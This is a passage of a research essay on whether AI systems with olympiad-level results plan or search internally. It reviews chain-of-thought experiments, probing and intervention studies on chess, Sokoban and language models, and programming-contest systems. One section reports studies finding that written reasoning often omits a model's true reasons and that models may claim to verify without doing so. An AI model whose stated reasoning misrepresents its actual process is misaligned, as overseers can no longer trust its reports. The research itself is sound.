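Cutting the chain of thought short is more informative than removing it, because it shows when the model reaches its answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME.

| Part of the chain kept | Correct answers | Problems where the kept part already contains the answer |
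|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 13% | 16% |
| First 50% | 33% | 38% |
| First 75% | 60% | 68% |

On most of these problems, the model couldn't give the answer after a quarter of the chain, as it could have if it had known the answer from the beginning. This is good evidence that its long reasoning on hard problems isn't a justification it writes after settling on an answer.

Shuffling the sentences of the finished chain of reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling its individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the chain. By the time the sentences were shuffled, one of them already stated the answer, and the model only had to find it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model could have reached that sentence by working in a different order.

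All these problems have short answers, and models may rely on the chain differently when they write a long proof. One consequence for judging proofs, according to He and colleagues, is that a judge that scores a text in a single pass can't check a step that hides a lot of serial work unless it redoes the work. A phrase like "one checks easily" can hide such a step. This may help explain why the open olympiad systems have their judges write an analysis before they give a score, though DeepSeek also wanted the criticism itself.

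### Models that learn to search in writing

Step-by-step work becomes search when the text includes alternatives. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) showed that a language model can learn to search entirely within its own writing. The researchers wrote twelve simple search programs for Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and recorded what the programs did as text, including the wrong turns. In one such text, the program tries to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. It tries five first operations and then five continuations of each. It then returns to the first continuation it found, which left 30 and 12, and subtracts 12 from 30 to get 18. Three of the 31 operations in the text form the solution.

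The researchers trained a small network from scratch on 500,000 of these texts, and an identical network on the same number of direct solutions with no mistakes. The first network solved 51% of new problems and the second 26%, even though 43% of the first network's training texts never reached the target.

Further training that rewarded correct answers improved the result by five or six points. The improved networks also solved about 36% of a set of problems that the search programs had failed to solve when producing the training texts. That figure overstates the advance, because a different one of the twelve programs might have solved many of those problems. The networks solved about 4% of the problems that none of the twelve could solve. The first network didn't simply copy one program, since the states it visited didn't closely match those of any single program.

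This is clearly internalised search, since no program directed the model while it answered. But the researchers had trained it to search. Countdown's search space is also tiny compared with that of an olympiad problem. With four numbers there are 24 possible first operations, then 12, then 4, which makes at most 1,152 sequences. A model can get far by trying many of them, but that approach would be hopeless for a proof.

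In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied how search arises when nobody writes it into the training data. They used the same reinforcement learning to train two models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on the game Countdown. Both models were poor at it to begin with. After about 30 training steps, Qwen began to write much longer answers, and it finished at about 60% correct, compared with about 30% for Llama.

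The researchers had a language model count four habits in the two models' texts:

- **verification**, or checking a result
- **backtracking**, or dropping an approach that isn't working
- **subgoal setting**, or choosing an intermediate target
- **backward chaining**, or working back from the desired result

Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama even before the training. After Llama was given worked examples that displayed the habits, it matched or exceeded Qwen with the same reinforcement learning. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well, as long as they showed the habits. Empty examples, and examples padded with placeholder text to the same length, left Llama at 30% to 35%, so the gain came from the habits rather than the extra length, at least in this game.

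When the examples had shown Llama all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. The weakened habits are closer to planning, because they involve choosing a step for the result it serves, whereas verification and backtracking support trial and error. Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't always push a model towards reasoning back from its goal. But each weakened habit persisted when the examples paired it with backtracking alone. The game also has at most 1,152 sequences, so a model has little reason to plan when it can guess and check. Setting subgoals may help far more in proofs, since a lemma is a subgoal.

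### Whether the text describes the real process

All of this relies on the model's written reasoning, which may not be the process that led to its answer. He and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025 which found that chains of thought often omit the true reasons for an answer. These findings don't conflict with their own theorems, which hold even for chains that no person could read. A model may need its chain to compute an answer even if the chain is misleading about why the model preferred that answer.

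Written reasoning is most likely to be decorative on easy problems. Qwen3-32B answered about a third of MATH-500 correctly with no chain of thought, so on such problems the written reasoning could be mostly unnecessary. The truncation experiment makes that unlikely for most AIME problems. Olympiad problems are harder still, so it is reasonable to extrapolate the result to them.

A model can search without describing its search. Late in training, the Qwen model studied by Gandhi and colleagues in 2025 stopped writing comments such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high", but it kept trying combinations until it found the right one. Counting such comments would wrongly suggest that the model had stopped checking its work. A model can also write "let me verify" and then verify nothing, so these counts are only a loose measure of what the model does.

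The Countdown texts of 2024 have the same gap by design. The researchers wrote out the current numbers, the target and each return to an earlier state, but left out the scores the search programs used to rank the options. A reader can see what the search tried and in what order, but not why. If the olympiad models' chains are similar, publishing them would settle whether the models search, but not why they choose one step over another, which is what the consequentialism claim is about.

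The little that OpenAI has described is weak evidence about planning. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a scheme for labelling the parts of a reasoning text, notes that when models check themselves they mostly check whether a step is logically valid. The phrases "seems hard" and "no progress", which Hsu often saw, are instead judgments about whether an approach is making progress, which is roughly what AlphaProof's network estimated for each partial proof. If such comments change what the model does next, it is using its own estimate of success to decide where to spend effort, which is a modest form of planning. If the model would have changed course anyway, the comments are only a by-product. Researchers could test this by deleting or reversing the comments and letting the model continue from there, though only OpenAI can do so for the 2025 model.

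## What the inside of the network shows about planning

A model could also hold a plan that it never writes down. The plan would be in the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process each token. Researchers can look for it by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from the activations. If a probe can predict a chess network's later moves from its activations on the current position, those activations contain information about the later moves. Researchers keep probes simple and also test them on networks with random weights, because a powerful classifier might work out the later moves by itself.

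A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information it finds. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6... A probe could predict its output far ahead, although the task needs no planning. Stronger evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers erase a future step from the activations or replace it with a different one. If the network's behaviour before that step changes to suit the new one, the represented step was helping to cause that behaviour. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, gave rhyming couplets to three families of open language models. Probes could read the coming rhyme in all three, but interventions showed that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on it.

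### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaZero, plays chess by combining a neural network with tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network processes a position once and gives a probability for each legal move, yet it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The paper examines whether the network considers later moves or only recognises moves that look good.

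The researchers selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version of it doesn't, because these are the most likely to need look-ahead. In the main example, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on another square. The paper counts each player's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third move, two turns after the knight's. For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered board on which the network preferred a different move. They then copied activations from the altered board into the network's processing of the original, one square at a time. They could do this because the network treats each of the 64 squares as a separate token.

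When they did this to the square where the third move would land, in the tenth of the network's 15 layers, the probability of the correct first move fell sharply, on average by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's square and the altered square, no other square had nearly as large an effect. The researchers also found one component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

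Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play per puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares several, which they would call search. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the fifth move also mattered in many positions, and found weak traces of the seventh. In puzzles with an alternative line, tampering with the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. This is some evidence that the network compares lines, although the results varied a lot with the type of position.

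Look-ahead also doesn't always decide the move. Jenner and colleagues limit their claim of look-ahead to tactically complex positions, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override it.

The network's training weakens the comparison with the olympiad models. This version of Leela chooses moves without running a search, but it learned by imitating the results of tree searches that an earlier version had run. It therefore shows that a network can learn look-ahead from a search program, but it does not show whether look-ahead can develop without one.

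### Plans in networks that learned Sokoban by trial and error

Better evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, with no built-in model of the rules and no search program. They counted it as planning only if it formed possible sequences of actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on the result.

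They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it, if either ever happened. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions joined up into routes from boxes to targets. The plan covered the rest of the level, much further ahead than Leela's two turns, though it often had flaws such as a missing arrow.

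The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels a direct route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the direct route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the predicted plan matched the player's later moves more closely. During training, the readable plans developed alongside the ability to solve more levels when given extra time. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker than the rest because most of it consists of examples like the blocked route.

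The interventions are more convincing. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same result, where the network normally takes the short one. They altered its activations to mark the squares of the short route as "never" and to point an arrow onto the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made random changes of similar size.

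| Layer altered | Player takes long route | Same, random change | Box takes long route | Same, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results of the random changes varied widely from trial to trial, so those figures are rough. But after the deliberate changes, the network still finished the puzzle by a worse route. Damage alone would be unlikely to do this so often, so the result is strong evidence that the arrows are part of how the network decides.

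*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Parts of the network's memory store the direction a box will move if it reaches a given square. The connections between them encode how each push changes a box's position, so the network has learned part of the game's rules. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route replace it. This is internalised search in the full sense, including a form of backtracking. The two Sokoban papers share an author, so they are not entirely independent, but they use different methods and their results agree.

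Reinforcement learning on outcomes was enough to produce this planning in the Sokoban network, which worked backwards from its targets without prompting. In the Countdown experiments, however, it weakened the tendency to work back from the target. The networks in the main Sokoban experiments were also suited to the game, with a layout that matches the board and several rounds of computation per move. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a more ordinary network too, but they say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

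### Words chosen in advance

Rhyming poetry is useful for studying whether a language model plans, because a line has to end on a word that rhymes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it began this second line, its activations already contained features (patterns of activity that researchers can match to concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit". Suppressing "rabbit" changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. The researchers then inserted either "rabbit" or "green" into the activations for 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

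This plan extends over one line, or about seven words. Haiku is therefore close to Ngo's example of a poet who thinks only a few words ahead, except that Haiku often has candidate words for the end of the line before it writes the rest. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are successes.

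Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard. They count a future word the model represents as planned only if that representation causes the model to write the word and also shapes the text before it. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may represent "Austin" early, but it would write "is" next anyway. To test whether a future word shapes earlier text, they used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". Among Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, only the largest did this reliably. Removing the features for the planned word made it worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them made smaller models better.

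That is planning one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time when writing couplets and often represented a rhyme early, but they found no sign that the models wrote the line to lead up to that rhyme. Whether a model plans a whole line may therefore vary between models. *What's the plan?*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, reports that altering activations could change rhymes and answers in many models. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Qwen-3 results, since a model might respond to an implanted word without planning one itself.

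*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, describes experiments on newer Claude models. Its method lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. After a first line ending in "night", Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented "fight" and wrote a line ending in "coming fight". When the researchers replaced the representation of "fight" with that of "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the change also affected the word before the rhyme.

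The paper also tests reasoning in several steps. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model represented "spider" without writing it, and replacing that representation with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the replacement produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 represented 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. These hidden intermediate results matter for reasoning, but the expression fixes their order. As in following a ball under cups, the model has no alternatives to choose between.

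Another experiment in the paper is more relevant to olympiad proofs. The researchers suppressed the strongest of these word-like representations while Sonnet 4.5 solved school mathematics problems. This hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Their explanation is that the model doesn't have to hold a step internally once it has written it down. If so, a model working for hours on a proof may keep much of its plan in its written working, and a search of its activations would find only part of that plan.

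### Planning during mathematics

Work from 2026 on mathematical reasoning mostly concerns school problems and artificial tasks. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) tests pairs of word problems where one needs more steps than the other. The researchers supplied enough worked steps for the shorter problem, then copied activations from that problem into the model's processing of the longer one. When they copied activations from the layers where the plan had formed, the model treated the steps as sufficient and moved on to its final answer too soon. Those layers therefore carry information about which operations remain. The plan covers the few calculations in a school problem, and the question largely determines them.

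Other results suggest that models don't plan far ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict final answers from models' activations as they wrote chains of thought. On simple tasks, the probes could predict the answer early. On tasks that combined several operations, their predictions were close to random until the last one or two steps, which the paper calls a "myopic planning horizon". But a solver can have a good plan without knowing the answer. A problem that asks for a proof gives the conclusion from the start, so a probe for the final answer would miss the kind of plan that matters there.

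*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tests look-ahead more directly, by having models pick the right branch in a network of points without writing anything down. A small transformer trained from scratch learned to look up to three steps ahead. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o reached only five, and the paper puts the limit on what models discovered by themselves at seven. The models were trained on whether their final choice was right, which the researchers think is too weak a signal to teach deeper strategies. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found signs of a similar limit in models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words. On short chains of reasoning, the vectors held the intermediate results that the answer depended on, but when the chain had seven steps, only the last intermediate result was easy to read.

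An olympiad proof can take dozens of steps. If these limits apply to the gold-level models, no single pass could plan a whole proof, and any long plan must depend on the written text. This extrapolates from small tasks, and much larger models might plan further ahead.

*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) describes a setup in which an ordinary language model writes the solution and a reasoning model takes over for a few tokens at a time. Words that mark planning made up 1.9% of the ordinary model's classifiable tokens but a third of the tokens the reasoning model took over. The ordinary model still did most of the routine arithmetic. Reasoning training may therefore matter most when a model is choosing a direction. This evidence comes from the text, though, and a planning word is only a rough sign of planning.

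The other finding, reviewed in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), is that probes could predict whether a reasoning model's present or future answers would be correct before the text showed it. Researchers used these predictions to stop the model early with little loss of accuracy. Such predictions could guide a search, but here the researchers used them, not the model. The paper treats findings from probes alone as only predictive unless interventions support them.

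*Steering LLMs for Formal Theorem Proving* (2025) is the study closest to actual proof steps. It altered a model's activations so that the model produced something like an informal thought alongside each Lean command. This improved proof search by pushing the model into a more structured format. The study did not test whether the model had planned a lemma in advance.

### From fixed rules to open-ended proof

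None of these studies examined a system that has won olympiad gold. They do establish that training can produce planning that runs without an outside search program. The Sokoban networks are the clearest example because they were also trained without one. So the lack of a search program in 2025 is no reason to think the gold-level models didn't plan. Since reinforcement learning shaped those models too, some internal planning seems likely, though probably over short distances.

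These experiments depend on several features of games that proofs lack. Bush and colleagues could list every possible label for a square in advance and check afterwards which one was right, but nobody can list every lemma a proof might use. Jenner and colleagues could move one piece and get a nearly identical board with a different best move, whereas a small change to a theorem may leave its proof intact or make the theorem false. Most theorems also have several valid proofs, so there is no single correct next step to compare with.

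The consequences of a step are also harder to predict in a proof. A push in Sokoban moves a box by one square, and the network learned that rule. Deciding whether a proposed lemma is true and whether it helps can be as hard as solving the original problem. Methods for reading activations also have trouble with proofs. The July 2026 method mainly detects concepts that correspond to a single token, and no single token corresponds to an idea like "remove a line along the edge and use induction".

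Another difference is that Leela chooses its move in one pass, whereas an olympiad model writes for hours and can reread its own text. If researchers erased a plan from the model's activations at one moment, the model might recover it from the text a few sentences later. To remove the plan, they would have to alter both the activations and the text.

Outsiders can't run such experiments on OpenAI's or Google's models, but DeepSeek has released the model behind its gold-level result. Problem 1 of the 2025 contest could serve as a test, because its solution counts points to find an edge line whose removal shrinks the problem. Researchers could suppress the model's internal representation of a smaller version of the problem before it writes the counting argument. If the model then stops looking for an edge line, it was counting points in order to shrink the problem, which would meet Hanna and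 Ameisen's standard for planning. If it writes the same argument anyway, a learned pattern is the better explanation.

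## Whether the same models win programming contests

A model with a general ability to solve hard problems should do well in more than one subject. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Google also entered their reasoning models in programming contests, with results at least as good as at the IMO. But a computer marks these contests, and contestants can usually run their programs and learn whether a submission has passed, so some of the outside checking that the IMO entries lacked was available.

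### The 2025 results

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the programming counterpart of the IMO. Over two days, contestants write programs for six problems worth 100 points each. The organisers split every problem into subtasks with different input limits and run each program on hidden test cases. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts.

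OpenAI's system competed in an online track with the same time limit and submission cap as the 330 human contestants. It ranked sixth against them and first among the AI entrants (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, 2025). *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's system scored 533.29 out of 600, while the best human scored 591.23.

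A year earlier, OpenAI's entry had narrowly missed bronze. The team had heavily fine-tuned a model for that contest and used artificial test cases and hand-made features to choose its submissions. In 2025 the team trained no model for the contest. Several general-purpose models wrote the programs, then another model and a simple heuristic chose which ones to submit.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university students. At the 2025 World Finals in Baku, 139 teams of three had five hours and one computer per team to solve 12 problems. A program had to pass every hidden test to count. Total time broke ties, and each wrong submission on a problem the team eventually solved added 20 minutes. OpenAI's system solved all 12, one more than the best human team. It solved 11 on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth.

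Google's Deep Think solved ten problems at the ICPC World Finals, which would have placed it second. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that it started ten minutes after the students and solved eight problems within 45 minutes and the other two within three hours. The ten included one that no human team solved. The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and accepted, but, like the IMO, it did not validate the system that produced them.

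The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo include a heuristic division, in which contestants compete for the highest score on an open-ended task. In July 2025, an OpenAI model worked on the task by itself for ten hours and came second. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer and former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho, beat it by about 9.5%, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025).

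### How far they were the same model

The connection is clearest at the IOI. Brown said that the strongest model in OpenAI's group had also won gold at the IMO. The team had found in its evaluations that this model was also the best at programming, and used it unmodified. But Brown didn't say in those remarks how many of the successful programs it wrote.

At the ICPC, OpenAI used GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model. According to a statement by OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted by Willison (2025), both wrote solutions and the experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5 answered 11 problems correctly, and the experimental model solved the last one. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that "the same models" had already won gold at the IMO and the IOI. That is plausible for the experimental model, although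 Rohaninejad's statement doesn't identify that model. It is hard to believe of GPT-5, which by Hsu's account lacked the olympiad methods and which fell short of bronze in MathArena's test.

GPT-5's record suggests that a model can excel at contest programming and still be poor at olympiad proofs. OpenAI's o3 had already shown a similar gap. Samadi and colleagues report that o3 reached gold level on the 2024 IOI problems by writing about 1,000 programs per problem, but the released o3 did much worse than GPT-5 in MathArena's test. So the olympiad methods contributed less to the programming medals than the phrase "the same models" implies. At the ICPC, the experimental model's own programs solved only one problem that GPT-5 couldn't.

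Nobody outside OpenAI knows which model came second at AtCoder. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) calls it "specially adapted", while The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it trained no system specifically for any of these contests. Both accounts may be true if OpenAI adapted the model to long tasks in general. According to Tworek, the AtCoder model and the olympiad model shared a reinforcement learning system, which is a weaker link than being the same model.

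Google used "an advanced version" of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for the ICPC. Lin and Cheng say the result builds directly on the IMO gold, but they don't claim that the model was identical. Google had used reinforcement learning to train the ICPC model to write code for some of the hardest problems programmers have faced and to learn from feedback on the results.

### The outside checks that came back

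Neither gold-level IMO model could run code. At the ICPC, OpenAI's models could compile and test programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, but had no internet access. Lin and Cheng write that several Gemini agents each proposed a solution, used terminals to run code and tests, and then revised the solutions "based on all attempts". In this generate-verify-refine loop, some of the feedback comes from running the code. A test can reveal that a program crashes, runs too slowly or gives a wrong answer, however convincing the model's reasoning was. Passing the tests doesn't prove that the program is right on every input.

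In programming contests, the judge checks each program during the contest, so a model can try again after a wrong one. At the IMO, a system submits one proof per problem and learns its mark after the contest. On the ICPC's hardest problem, the experimental model chose a wrong program to submit eight times before it chose a correct one. Under IMO conditions, its first choice would have been final.

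The IOI's 50 submissions make choosing even easier. In the earlier example of 128 attempts with a 2% success rate, a judge that passed one flawed attempt in 20 left a 29% chance of submitting a correct one. Only about nine attempts would pass that judge, so at the IOI the system could submit them all, with about a 92% chance that at least one was correct. Human contestants also get 50 submissions and may run code, so this isn't an unfair advantage, but it makes a good IOI score weaker evidence of reliable self-judgement than a good IMO score.

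### An open reproduction

OpenAI hasn't published the details of its 2025 IOI system. Samadi and colleagues, at Nvidia, built an open procedure called GenCluster and ran it on the same problems after the contest. They used gpt-oss-120b, a general reasoning model that OpenAI has released for anyone to run, without further training. For each of the 39 subtasks, the procedure works as follows:

1. The model writes 5,000 programs in parallel. GenCluster discards those that don't compile.
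2. The model writes 100 programs that generate test inputs and 100 validators, which check whether an input obeys the rules of the problem. GenCluster keeps an input if at least 75% of the validators approve it, until it has 100 inputs.
3. GenCluster runs every candidate on these inputs and groups together the ones that give identical outputs. It drops any group that produces an empty output.
4. The program with the longest reasoning behind it represents its group in a tournament. Each representative plays ten matches against randomly chosen rivals, and the model decides which of the two programs is better. The number of wins determines the ranking of the groups.
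5. GenCluster submits programs from the groups in ranked order, starting with the hardest subtask of each problem, within the limit of 50. When a subtask is solved, it moves to the next.

The third step has no counterpart for proofs. Two correct programs can look different and still give the same outputs, so a computer can group thousands of candidate programs by their outputs without knowing which are correct.

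GenCluster scored 446.75 points in a single run, just above the gold threshold of 438.3. With 50 candidates per subtask instead of 5,000, its average score was 332.27. The table shows the results of other ways of choosing which candidates to submit, with the same 5,000 candidates and submission limit.

| Way of choosing submissions | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| At random | 300.10 |
| Longest reasoning first | 277.36 |
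| Largest groups first | 299.87 |
| Groups whose outputs agree most with those of all candidates | 314.22 |
| Tournament, with a random program representing each group | 406.49 |
| Tournament, ranked by average score | 441.11 |
| Tournament, ranked by wins (GenCluster) | 446.75 |

Agreement among candidates is a poor guide because on hard problems most of them are wrong, often in similar ways. Using the model's comparisons scored more than 130 points higher than the best method without them, so sorting the programs with tests did not remove the need for the model's judgement. That judgement only had to be approximately right, since one of the 50 highest-ranked groups contained the best solution for 35 of the 39 subtasks.

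GenCluster used about 7.3 billion tokens on the programs and about as many again on the tournament. OpenAI's system still scored 87 points more. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computation it used, so the gap could come from a better model, more attempts or better selection. GenCluster shows that a general model with no contest-specific training can reach IOI gold when an ordinary program organises its attempts.

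### Results in 2026

OpenAI returned to AtCoder in July 2026 and won both divisions. For the heuristic division, the organisers had picked a problem that they hoped would favour humans, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score. The algorithm division asks for exact solutions to mathematically difficult problems, and OpenAI's 2025 models had not been good enough to enter it. In 2026 its system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human.

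Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program around it for using more test-time compute. The system solved three of the problems quickly, as it had most problems in the team's earlier tests. It failed several times on the other two, and solved the first of them only after about three hours. Psyho commented that AI used to either find a solution quickly or be helpless, and that this has changed. The public accounts don't show whether the persistence came from the model or from the surrounding program.

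In August 2026, Nvidia ran a system on the IOI problems during the contest, before the organisers published them. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 535.4, above the gold threshold of 361.12. The human champion, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 (also reported in People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). Ficek and colleagues believe no AI had previously outscored the best human on an IOI problem set. The run was unofficial and the IOI didn't supervise it, so the result rests on Nvidia's own report. The system kept to the contestants' time and submission limits but used up to 760 processors.

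Nvidia's method, GenCorrect, uses the contest judge more fully than GenCluster did. In each of five rounds, the model writes 200 programs for a problem, and the software submits ten that differ from one another as much as possible. The next round's instructions include three earlier programs and the best score so far on every subtask. For the live contest, the researchers increased the last round to 1,000 programs and selected among them with generated tests. The table shows the average results on the 2025 contests for a small model with 3 billion active parameters and a large one with 55 billion.

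| Contest and model | After round 1 | After round 5 | Gold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025, small model | 360.6 points | 468.2 points | 438.3 points |
| IOI 2025, large model | 343.9 points | 502.0 points | 438.3 points |
| ICPC 2025, small model | 8.6 problems | 9.4 problems | 9 problems |
| ICPC 2025, large model | 9.0 problems | 9.6 problems | 9 problems |

The large model gained 158 points at the IOI, where the judge gives a score for each subtask, but only 0.6 problems at the ICPC, where the judge gives only a pass or a fail. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the ICPC's verdicts give the model less information. Much of the IOI gain seems to have come from finding good programs the model could already write. By their measurements, if the large model could submit 200 independent attempts at every problem, its best results would total 505 points, almost exactly what GenCorrect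 achieved with 50 submissions.

### Why success carries over

Transfer, in the strict sense, would mean that a model trained on proofs became good at programming without practising it. None of these contests tested that. Google trained Gemini on difficult programming problems. OpenAI hasn't listed the tasks it used to train its general-purpose olympiad model, but programming is an obvious subject for reinforcement learning because a computer can score the attempts. The model that won gold at both the IMO and the IOI was therefore almost certainly trained on both skills. Its success at both is an achievement, since a system OpenAI had specially adapted missed bronze at the 2024 IOI, but it is evidence of breadth rather than transfer.

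Contest programming is also close to contest mathematics. The ICPC problem that only AI systems solved was to set the valves in a network of ducts so that liquid fills a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or anywhere in between, so there are infinitely many settings. Gemini's solution gives each reservoir a weight for how strongly to favour it. For any fixed set of weights, a standard technique finds the best valve settings. By the minimax theorem, a result from game theory, the original problem then reduces to finding the weights that restrict the flow most. The program finds them by repeatedly narrowing a range, which works because the space of possibilities is shaped like a bowl. Nearly all the difficulty is in the mathematics rather than the code. Psyho similarly described AtCoder's algorithm problems as requiring a lot of thought and relatively little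 implementation.

Contest problems in both subjects also have exact statements and solutions that a person can find in a few hours. Heuristic contests fit this pattern less well, because they have no finished answer to recognise and contestants must decide for hours how to keep improving their solutions. OpenAI's results there in 2025 and 2026 are better evidence of broad skill than another gold on exact problems would be, although the model can still use an automatic score to judge its progress.

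Nvidia's experience supports a third explanation, that methods carry over more easily than trained models do. Its 2026 systems for the IMO and the IOI both started from Nemotron 3 Ultra, but Nvidia fine-tuned separate versions on proofs and on programs. Both teams had a model learn from a stronger model's work, write many attempts, and revise the promising ones. Reinforcement learning mattered less than the companies' 2025 announcements might suggest. Imitating another model's solutions raised the small programming model's average score for a single attempt at the IOI from 21.7% to 46.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 48.5%. Ficek and colleagues add that their findings may not generalise beyond competitive programming.

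Ashvin Nair, who worked on o1 and o3 at OpenAI before he moved to the coding company Cursor, is more sceptical about generality. In Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), a podcast interview, he said that reinforcement learning on language models "doesn't really generalize beyond the training distribution that much". He meant that a model can become the best in the world at the kinds of task it practised with fairly little effort, but improves much less at others. He said that in 2022 he would have taken an IOI gold to mean that AI was solved. Yet little changed after models won gold. Companies were still struggling to automate most programming jobs, even though most programmers can't compete at the IOI at any decent level. He proposed training models on economically useful tasks as well.

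Nair saw the training from the inside, which few commentators on these contests did. But he offered impressions rather than measurements, and his remedy matches his employer's strategy of building its models and its product together. He acknowledged some generalisation, "in interesting ways". The 2026 victories don't contradict him, because contest programming is the kind of task that developers include in training. It would count against him, and support Yudkowsky's comparison with the red and blue cars, if a model practised only proofs, or only contest problems, and then became much better at work with vague goals and slow feedback. Until someone runs such an experiment, these medals fit both Yudkowsky's view and Nair's.

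## What removing the formal verifier changes in the argument about goals

The 2024 and 2025 Google systems differed in too many ways to show what the verifier alone contributed. ByteDance's Seed-Prover and DeepSeek's system make a cleaner comparison because they attempted the same problems. Seed-Prover wrote its proofs in Lean and solved five of the six 2025 problems, according to Shao and colleagues. DeepSeek's system later solved five of them in prose. A language model proposes the proofs in both systems, so the main difference is what checks them. Lean checks Seed-Prover's proofs, while a model checks DeepSeek's, and in one experiment the same model wrote and checked them. This difference could matter to the argument about goals because it changes where proofs are judged, what training rewards, which tasks the method can reach and how the system decides to stop.

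### Where the judging happens

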